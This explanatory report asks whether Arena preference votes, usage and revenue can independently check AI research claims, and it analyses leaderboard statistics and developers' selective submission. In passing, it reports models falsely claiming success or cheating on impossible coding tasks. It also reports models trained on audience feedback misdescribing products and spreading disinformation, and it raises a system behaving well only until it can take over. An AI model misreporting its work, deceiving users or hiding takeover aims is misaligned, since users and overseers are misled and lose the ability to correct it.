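# User votes, usage and revenue as outside checks on AI progress

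## What an outside check on AI research must do

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. When a company releases a new model, it usually claims the model is better than the last one, and it often credits a particular piece of research, such as a new training method. The same company ran the research, chose most of the tests and sells the product, so customers, investors, regulators and other researchers who have to rely on the claim look for an outside check. An outside check is evidence about a research claim that the company making the claim does not produce or control.

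Research on these models has two broad aims. Capabilities research tries to improve what a model can do when it is trying to do a task. Alignment research deals with whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including whether it is honest and stays within its instructions. The difference is easiest to see on impossible tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites tests with impossible coding tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Better programming skill would not make those tasks possible, so the figures measure how a model behaves when it can't succeed.

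Outsiders provide three kinds of evidence about a model, which are votes, usage and revenue. On some websites, a user types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. Each choice is a preference vote, and a preference leaderboard ranks models from many such votes. The largest is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Developers measure usage by counting users and the volume of work they send, and revenue is the money that outsiders pay them.

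### The argument from users and buyers

A common view among people who write about AI safety is that signals of this kind exist for capability and not for alignment. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. If research makes a model more capable, users and buyers will notice, and their votes, usage and spending will reveal it.
2. People can trust research that outsiders check in this way, even if they cannot follow the research itself. They can therefore hand it over to AI systems and judge those systems by results.
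3. Alignment research has no comparable judge.
4. So alignment research is harder to verify than capabilities research, and harder to hand over safely.

A reader of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argued on the online forum LessWrong that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by "relatively easy objective measures such as revenue from AI", and later perhaps by global chip and electricity production, while people can evaluate alignment only by their own, possibly faulty, judgement. The reader added that one can always recover from a failure in capabilities research and try again. Carlsmith basically agreed, saying that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

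Another reply to the essay describes a market check that seems to require little expertise. An AI system gets a bank account holding $100,000 and the promise of a reward if its owner can later withdraw $1 billion. The owner waits a year after the withdrawal before paying the reward, so that lawyers, accountants or the police have time to find any wrongdoing. The owner doesn't need to understand any of the system's business decisions.

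Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, instead emphasizes the safety of the feedback. A developer could train an AI system to make money in a virtual trading account, then in a real one, then by raising a company's valuation through any legal means. Each step brings the feedback closer to what the developer wants and puts more money at risk, but even an irresponsible firm could probably repeat this process several times and learn something. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for alignment, because it would mean releasing a misaligned system far more capable than people and correcting the mistake after the catastrophe.

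Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Capabilities researchers train a model, score it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers care most about whether a deployed model will do serious harm, but they cannot observe that, so they use stand-ins such as honesty tests and then have to judge what the results imply.

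These writers rely on different measures of AI progress. A developer can run a benchmark on its own model in an afternoon, which makes capabilities research easy to steer, but a score that the developer produced is not an outside check. Revenue is an outside check, but it is slow and imprecise. Much of the first premise's plausibility seems to come from benchmarks, while its claim to independence rests entirely on users and markets. The argument needs a single signal that is both easy to steer by and independent of the developer.

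There are two objections to the claim that capabilities research has a stronger outside check than alignment research. The first is that the check on capabilities is also weak. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts which research fields AI will speed up first, and a reader commented that measuring capability gets slow and difficult once the tasks of interest take weeks. The second is that alignment has outside signals of its own. For example, *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* counts training on human feedback as alignment work that "easily pays for itself by producing a more valuable model".

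Carlsmith's own position is less clear-cut than the argument his readers drew from it. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by a number that either goes up or doesn't, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In what he calls normal science, people run experiments and argue about what they mean, and he thinks the human record there is fairly strong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people think and argue but never get to see the answer. Capabilities research relies heavily on numbers, though it also needs experimental judgement. Much alignment research is normal science, and parts of it have numbers too. He worries mostly about conceptual alignment work, such as deciding which dangers to plan for or whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

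In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems did alignment research on ten known failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits. The paper lists as a limitation that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. So some claims in alignment research can be checked and others can't. The same is probably true of capabilities research, though the boundary is in a different place. The forecast of research speed-ups rates the quality of feedback in each field from 1 to 10. Its five capabilities fields average 7.5 and its five safety fields average 3.4. The scores blend one person's judgement with ratings from AI models, and the author warns of high uncertainty, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The scores also don't show who supplies the feedback.

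### Five tests for a signal

Whether votes, usage or revenue can serve as outside checks on AI research depends on how each is generated. Five properties matter, and a signal can have some but not others.

*Independence from the claimant.* Evidence that starts with outsiders is not fully independent if the developer selects or reports it. Users cast the votes, but the developer decides which model to enter. Companies also count their own users and announce their own revenue. The same problem arises in alignment. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) writes that the best overall measure his team at Anthropic has is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. He reports that users' impressions agree with the audits, but this summary of outside impressions comes from Anthropic.

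An outside check must be *sensitive to the property claimed*, meaning that its result would be different if the claim were false. Someone asking for a dinner recipe will not notice that a model has become able to prove harder theorems, so their vote carries almost no information about that ability. Alignment can be even harder to check this way. A commenter on the forecast above describes the central safety question as whether a system behaves well because it is aligned, or because behaving well serves it until it has enough power to take over. Both systems would behave the same way in front of users, so both would get the same votes and subscriptions.

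An outside check must resist being optimised. Once developers train a model to raise a signal, the signal can rise without any improvement in the property it stood for. How well a signal resists this depends on how much easier it is to raise the signal than to make the improvement. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested the problem directly by training language models on feedback from simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models got better at winning those audiences over, but the sales models also began to misdescribe products, the campaign models became more inflammatory, and the social media models spread disinformation, in one example by inflating a death toll. Because the audiences were simulated, the experiment shows that this pressure exists in training, but not how far real customers would reward it.

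An outside check must be able to trace an improvement to its cause. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in its training data, size, training methods and often its price and the app around it. If usage then rises, any of these could be responsible, and so could an advertising campaign. The argument from users and buyers overlooks this problem when it shifts from a premise about a better product to one about trustworthy research. Even if buyers judge the product correctly, their choices may not show which of fifty research results improved it, or whether some made it worse. Finding that out requires changing one thing at a time and comparing the results.

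An outside check must be fast enough to inform the decision that depends on it. The billion-dollar bank account tests one AI system well, but it yields a single result, more than a year late. Benchmarks are quicker, but the commenter on the forecast expects that advantage to shrink. Once a model does well on most tasks that take a week, running it on harder ones takes a long time to return useful information, so developers must either work hard to speed up the evaluation or use a proxy that is quicker to measure. The commenter exempts efficiency work, which holds the model's abilities constant, and the initial training on text, which already has a good proxy in how well the model predicts text. In alignment, a check can come too late to prevent harm. Bowkis and colleagues note that later experiments in physics tend to expose a wrong result, whereas an over-optimistic safety assessment could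 lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

The requirements for an outside check are separate from whether AI systems can take over the research. David Demitri Africa lists five properties that decide how quickly AI automates a research task: easy verification, a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data and few separate fields to combine. A developer's capabilities research could have all five, and so be very easy to automate, without any outsider having checked it.

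### How far a signal should move a belief

Most signals pass these tests only partly, so a reader needs a way to judge how strongly a partial pass supports a claim. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

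Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. To apply it, one divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then multiplies the odds one gave the claim beforehand by the result.

A developer claims a real advance, and its new model takes first place on a preference leaderboard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real advance yields first place 60% of the time and no advance yields it 30% of the time. First place should then double a reader's odds that the claim is true. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely should move from odds of 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. A more sceptical reader who began at 20% should move from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, though the sceptic still thinks the claim is probably false.

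Missing first place is also evidence. On the same numbers, it happens 40% of the time with an advance and 70% without, a ratio of about 0.57, which lowers the first reader's estimate from 50% to 36%. A developer who announces only the wins withholds evidence that would have lowered the estimate.

The tests correspond to the two halves of the fraction. If developers find ways to reach first place without any advance, the bottom number rises. At 50% instead of 30%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and first place raises a 50% belief only to 55%. If voters can't perceive the kind of advance that the developer claims, the top number falls to 30%, the ratio is 1, and the reader's belief should stay at 50%. More votes won't help in that case, because they only identify the first-place model more precisely, and first place is no longer evidence about the claim.

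Traceability changes the claim being tested. A leaderboard win might have a likelihood ratio of 2 for "this model is better" but barely above 1 for "this training method made it better", since the model could have won for other reasons. Speed doesn't change the ratio, only whether the result arrives in time for the reader to use it.

Signals that agree add less evidence when one leads to the others. Suppose that votes, usage and revenue each carry a ratio of 2. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to 8 and a 50% belief in a real advance would rise to 89%. But first place on a leaderboard brings press coverage, which brings users, some of whom pay. If usage and revenue would have followed first place just as often without a real advance, they add nothing once the reader knows about first place, and the belief should rise only to 67%. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem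 in safety evidence. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is safe but all rest on one assumption about how models work, and anyone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

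## Reading a leaderboard score built from user votes

The weight a reader should give to first place on a preference leaderboard depends on how the site turns votes into a ranking. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) used 9,241,799 votes to rank 427 models on its text leaderboard. Two Google models led the ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520.

### From a prompt to a vote

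Anyone can vote on Arena for free. The site picks two models to answer a visitor's prompt and shows the answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, which keeps a company's reputation from influencing the choice. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then draws a new pair of models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't count towards the ranking. Some of the anonymous models are unreleased versions that companies are testing privately under codenames.

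Many votes don't pick a winner. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?*. Voters chose the left answer 35.8% of the time and the right answer 36.7%. In the other 27.5%, they chose a tie or rejected both answers.

Arena pools everyone's votes. The basic calculation uses only which two models were compared and the result of the vote, not the prompt, who voted or why.

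### From votes to a score

Arena could simply rank models by the share of votes they win. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, explains the flaw in that approach: a win over a weak model would count as much as a win over a strong one, so the result would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking items that people compare in pairs. It gives each model one number, the Bradley–Terry score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other:

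$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon differ by 7 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.0175, and the formula then gives a probability of about 51% that a voter prefers Carbon to Argon. A 100-point gap gives about 64%, and a 400-point gap about 91%. The tenth-ranked model on the November leaderboard had 1,501 points, so even against it Carbon should win only about 54% of the time.

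Arena's software calculates the scores by maximum likelihood, meaning it finds the scores that make the votes people cast most probable. An upset therefore affects the scores more than an expected result does. For example, the formula gives a model only a 9% chance of losing to an opponent 400 points below it, so such a loss moves the two scores closer together. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each model.

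The scores resemble chess players' Elo ratings, and Arena used Elo at first. Elo updates a rating after every game, whereas Arena now calculates scores from all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes the trade-off. A rating that updates after every vote adapts when the kind of votes coming in changes, but it keeps fluctuating. Scores calculated from all the votes converge on the true scores, if true scores exist.

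### Confidence intervals and ties

Arena has only a sample of the possible votes, so every score has some error, and Arena reports a 95% confidence interval around each one. If Arena could rerun the voting many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the score that unlimited votes would give. In the example published with the site's ranking code (LMArena's *Arena-Rank*), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.07 and an interval from 1,117.61 to 1,130.53, or about 6.5 points either side. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many votes.

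Confirming a small lead takes a lot of votes. If two models were compared only with each other and one won 51% of the time, it would take about 9,600 votes before the 95% confidence interval for its win rate excluded 50%. More votes can establish that the lead is real, but the lead is still small.

Arena publishes a rank spread next to each model's rank. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's interval. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

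Two models can be tied on Arena even when the votes separate them. Suppose every score on the November leaderboard had an interval of 5 points either side (an invented width). Carbon's interval would run from 1,522 to 1,532 and Argon's from 1,515 to 1,525. Argon's is the only other interval that reaches above 1,522, so Carbon's rank spread would be 1 to 2. Argon's would be 1 to 4, so the two would be tied. Gemini 4 Neon, in third place with 1,512, would have a spread of 2 to 7. Its spread and Carbon's both include rank 2, so Arena's rule would also make them a tie, even though their score intervals don't touch.

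Huang and colleagues measured the fragility of first place differently, by asking how few votes someone would have to delete to change it. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and fitted all the scores again to confirm that the order had changed. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In both of those votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a far weaker model, in one case the model in 43rd place and in the other the model in 45th. The same check on other data gave these results:

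| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Arena, questions about images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert voters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose deletion would most affect the ranking, but deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Their result mainly shows how narrow the lead was, and the basketball figure suggests that such results are common wherever the best competitors are close. The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, was harder to change, which they attribute to its expert voters and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have left a wider gap at the top. The November 2026 leaderboard has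 about 160 times as many votes as the text data they examined, so two votes would move its scores far less.

### What the score leaves out

Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave every predicted win rate unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and Arena has to choose a reference point. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, Arena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and scored every other model relative to it. A score of 1,527 has no meaning on its own, and it can't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

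Voters who choose "both are bad" are judging quality in absolute terms. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change over that time. For the same pair, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across all the votes in the study, that share averaged 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner stayed flat. Voters' standards apparently rose while their view of which model was better did not change. A Bradley–Terry score measures only how models compare, so it doesn't show whether people have become less satisfied with all of them.

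The score also depends on what voters ask. In the 2025 data, Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of prompts concerned software development or AI. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them, which probably adds noise. The ranking also changed with the topic. Its rank correlation with the overall ranking (1 means complete agreement, around 0 means no relation) was over 0.93 for questions about home maintenance but 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing, so the overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model for that work.

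Finally, a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, and these change often. Arena added models to at least one of its leaderboards on each of four consecutive days in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Unless one score per model describes voters' choices perfectly, a model's score can rise or fall because its opponents have changed. If the description were perfect, new opponents would only make the existing scores more precise.

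### Whether one score per model is enough

If each model has a single score, the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, then A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested this rule in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), using 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models. They expected it to fail for closely related models, such as two versions of the same model. When two answers are nearly identical, voters can only compare the few details that differ, so the better model should win more consistently than its overall score implies.

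Votes between related models were more one-sided than votes between unrelated models with the same gap in score. Each pair was labelled by how closely related the models were before any votes were examined. For two versions of the same model, the estimated effect was as if the score gap were 1.37 times as large (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

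Those multipliers leave out ties. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half-wins, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. In a newer set of votes, about a thirteenth of the size, the effect was in the same direction but much more uncertain. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard, moving the average model by 2.2 points and none by more than 8.

The error does matter to someone checking a company's claim that its new model beats its old one, because Arena's scores make the gap between them look smaller than it is. Direct votes between the two models are better evidence. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

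The rule about A, B and C follows from a broader principle, the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Arena's votes can't test this because Arena only shows two answers at a time. Bakshi and colleagues instead had four AI models judge sets of three answers. In some sets, two of the answers came from closely related models. In others, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of those two. When both related models were present, the odds of judges choosing the third model over the related model that was never replaced were about 10% higher, because the related models took votes mainly from each other. When they compared choices within single prompts, the effect shrank to about 3% and could have been zero. This is weaker evidence than the Arena result, since the judges were not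 people.

A single score can also hide disagreement among voters. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is a gap of about 70 points. The gap is the same whether every voter leans slightly towards A or 60% of voters always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. In the divided case, models like A could fill the top ten and leave out everything that 40% of voters like best. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab et al., 2026) proposes a ranking method to limit this problem. The method requires that no large group of users prefer a model outside the top places to every model in them. The more top places there are, the smaller a group can be and still count as large. Using Arena data, the paper shows that the standard Bradley–Terry ranking can break this requirement.

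Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of the 115 people in an early Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times. Using Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.04, which is almost no relationship. Using Elo ratings calculated from the same votes, it was 0.43. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

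That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Each person wrote about 59 prompts on average, and the dataset had 20 models, so a typical model appeared in only about six of a person's votes. With six votes, chance can easily shift a model's win rate by 20 percentage points, so even 115 people with identical tastes would produce very different rankings. The answer also depends heavily on the calculation, as the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 shows. Simulating voters who all followed the overall scores would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

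Gârbacea and colleagues have some evidence of real differences between people. They predicted individual Bradley–Terry scores from what people asked about and how they wrote, with 12% less error than giving everyone the average scores. But they tested this on only 18 people and chose the prediction model's design by its error on those same people, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

### How style control enters the formula

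Voters may prefer an answer for its length or layout, so Arena also offers a style-controlled ranking. Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates the effect of these features and removes it from the scores. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran Arena, began with four features: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The adjustment adds a term for each feature to the Bradley–Terry formula:

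$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\ln 10 \cdot \frac{R_A - R_B}{400} + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number into a probability. Each $z$ measures how the two answers differ on one feature, such as length, and each $\gamma$ is the weight of that feature. The software estimates the weights and the models' scores together from the votes. If the answers don't differ in style, every $z$ is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

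Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers and the length term is 0.2 (an invented figure). A would then win about 55% of the votes and, without style control, appear to lead by about 35 points. With style control, the formula attributes the extra wins to length and gives both models the same score.

According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been the default view on Arena since May 2025. In that view, a 100-point gap means a 64% win rate only when the two answers match on the measured style features. Carbon's 51% win rate against Argon also assumes this match, so the actual votes between them could split differently if their answers differ in style.

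The ranking also depends on which features Arena chooses to include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added terms for emoji and for how positive an answer's tone is. xAI's Grok 3 and the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose.

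## Checking whether a leaderboard place was selected or gamed

Arena's confidence intervals account for random variation in one model's votes, but not for a developer entering ten models and announcing only the best one.

### How selective submission raises a score

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a new model that differ slightly in the last stage of training. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of October 2026, allows the developer to submit all ten before release. Arena shows each version to voters under an anonymous label. Once a version has at least 1,000 votes and a stable score, Arena sends the result privately to the developer and takes the version down. The developer can also withdraw a version earlier. The developer then releases the highest scorer, and the public never sees the other nine scores. Running unreleased versions on a leaderboard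 without publishing their scores is called private testing, and publishing only the winner is called selective submission.

The winner's score will usually be too high, even if all ten versions are equally good, because the version that comes first has probably had good luck in its votes. If $N$ equal variants have a true score of $\mu$ and normally distributed errors with standard error $\sigma$, the expected score of the winner is

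$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + m_N\,\sigma, \qquad m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one variant's error, measured in standard errors, falls below $x$. The term $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that all the other variants' errors fall below $x$, so the integral is the average error of whichever variant wins. The value of $m_N$ is zero with one variant and 1.54 with ten, so the winner of ten variants averages 1.54 standard errors above its true score.

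The standard error of a model's score depends on how many votes the model has received. After $n$ votes, a model that wins about half its comparisons has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ in its win rate. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points.

| Variants tested | Winner's luck, in standard errors | Inflation at 1,000 votes each | Inflation at 3,000 votes each |
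|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

These figures ignore ties, which make scores slightly less noisy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 real Arena matches, with a median of only 163 per model, and found that picking the best of 27 gained 45 points. The formula gives 54 for that number of votes without allowing for ties, so the two results agree fairly well.

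In practice the ten variants won't be equally good, so part of the winner's lead will be real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure) and each has 1,000 votes, for a standard error of 11. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 11^2}$, or about 23 points, and the winner should score about 35 points above the average variant. Real differences account for $20^2/(20^2+11^2)$, or 77%, of that lead, which is about 27 points, and luck accounts for the other 8.

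New votes separate luck from voters' real preference. If Arena scored the released model only on votes cast after release, the 8 points from luck would disappear and the other 27 would remain. If it added 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000, about a third of the 8 points would remain. But the 27 points only show that Arena's voters prefer this variant to the other variants tested. A developer could gain them by trying ten tones of voice on the same underlying model, without any advance in capability.

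Luck also affects leaderboards that allow no private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting any set of noisy scores pushes lucky models towards the top. Petroleum engineers documented this problem, called the winner's curse, in 1971 in auctions for oil leases. Private testing makes it worse because one developer gets many chances at a lucky score, and outsiders can't correct for attempts they don't know about.

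### The evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, is the main study of how developers use private testing. Several of its authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. They also had data that few outsiders could get, including the prompts Arena had sent to Cohere's models. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, they describe asking Arena's organisers in November 2024 about differences in how they treated developers, and learning that some developers were privately testing several model variants.

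Altogether, the data covered about 2 million comparisons, which Arena calls battles, between 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes private models from the data it publishes. To find them, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. Arena automatically discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions did not affect the scores. The method is approximate, since a model can name the wrong company.

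"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, Meta had 43. Reka, a small startup, had one, and no academic laboratory had any. These counts may exaggerate how much more Meta tests than other companies do, because the period included the Llama 4 launch.

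Singh and colleagues then estimated how much such testing could raise a score. In a simulation, they drew the true scores of a family of variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and kept the highest. With ten variants, the best scored about 100 points more than a single submission would on average. They also showed that a developer whose models were weaker on average could outrank a stronger developer that submitted only once.

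They tested the idea on Arena itself with Cohere's models. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had scored well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

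The study also examines unequal access to Arena. On their busiest days, Google and OpenAI each had at least one model in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the model receives, whereas developers whose models another company hosts could typically request only 20% of the data.

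Those prompts are useful because they recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data to see what a developer could gain from it. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. An AI model judged the answers.

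| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. The model trained without Arena data was weak, which left plenty of room for gains, and the study did not test the three models with real voters. Still, the study shows that Arena data can improve a model's performance on Arena-like prompts without improving it elsewhere.

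Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to voters, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the scores of the remaining models. In a simulation with four models, voters' prompts changed halfway through, and removing one model at that point changed the ranking of the other three.

### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply that disputes most of the study's main claims. On some of them, the two sides are describing different things:

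- *Open models.* Arena objected to a claim that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard and gave the share of open models as 40.9%. It said the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues treat open-weight and fully open-source models as separate categories, so the two percentages probably answer different questions. Neither contradicts the estimate that open-weight models received 29.7% of the data.
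- *Preferential treatment.* Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The comparison leaves out Meta and Google, the two developers with the most variants in the study.
- *An unstated policy.* Arena had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.
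- *The 112% gain.* Arena said the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so it showed nothing about Arena's own scores. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation comes from existing models, though, and may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.
- *Unequal sampling.* Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. Its policy adds that the score calculation corrects for this. The correction addresses bias in the scores, but the favoured developers still receive more data.

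Arena said the identical copies' scores were within their margins of error, and it gave the second copy's score as 1,054. The margins were ±27 points for one copy and about ±20 for the other. With errors that large, two identical models would differ by 15 points or more roughly a third of the time, so Arena is right that the result is ordinary noise. But selective submission exploits such noise, and errors of this size would give the best of ten identical copies about 18 extra points.

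Arena also defended the practice itself, saying that helping developers find the variant that best matches people's preferences was "a positive thing", according to the news site The Decoder. That defence is fair if the reader wants to know which model Arena's voters like, but weaker if the developer presents the score as evidence of a research advance.

### Why one side says 100 points and the other says 11

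The largest disagreement is about how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while Arena's gives about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

The two simulations measure different effects. Arena assumed identical variants, so only luck could inflate the top score, and its result is close to the 14 points in the table above. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena explains that the study's simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that the result depends on how large those differences are assumed to be. The arithmetic supports this. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, their scores must have a standard deviation of about 65 points. The error from 3,000 votes is only about 6 points, so nearly all of the 100 points would come from real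 differences.

The study has little evidence that variants differ that much. Its one relevant measurement is the 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B. If that gap is typical of two variants, variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 34 points, and the best of ten would score about 52 points above the average. This estimate rests on a single pair, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

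Arena's figure of 11 points is the better estimate of the gain from luck alone, provided that each variant has 3,000 votes. Arena's policy requires only 1,000. Before the study, Arena had put privately tested models on the leaderboard after 2,000 votes, including those cast during the private test. Even 11 points matters at the top, where the first and second models were 7 points apart in November 2026 and the first and tenth were 26 apart. A developer who tries many variants and keeps the voters' favourite can probably gain several times as much, and new votes won't remove that gain.

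### What changed afterwards

Arena said it was working with the authors to amend the paper. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, reports the 112% gain on ArenaHard, while an earlier abstract reported it on the Arena distribution generally. The newer abstract also leaves out the names of Meta, Google and OpenAI, but it keeps the claims about 27 private variants, selective disclosure, unequal sampling and overfitting to Arena.

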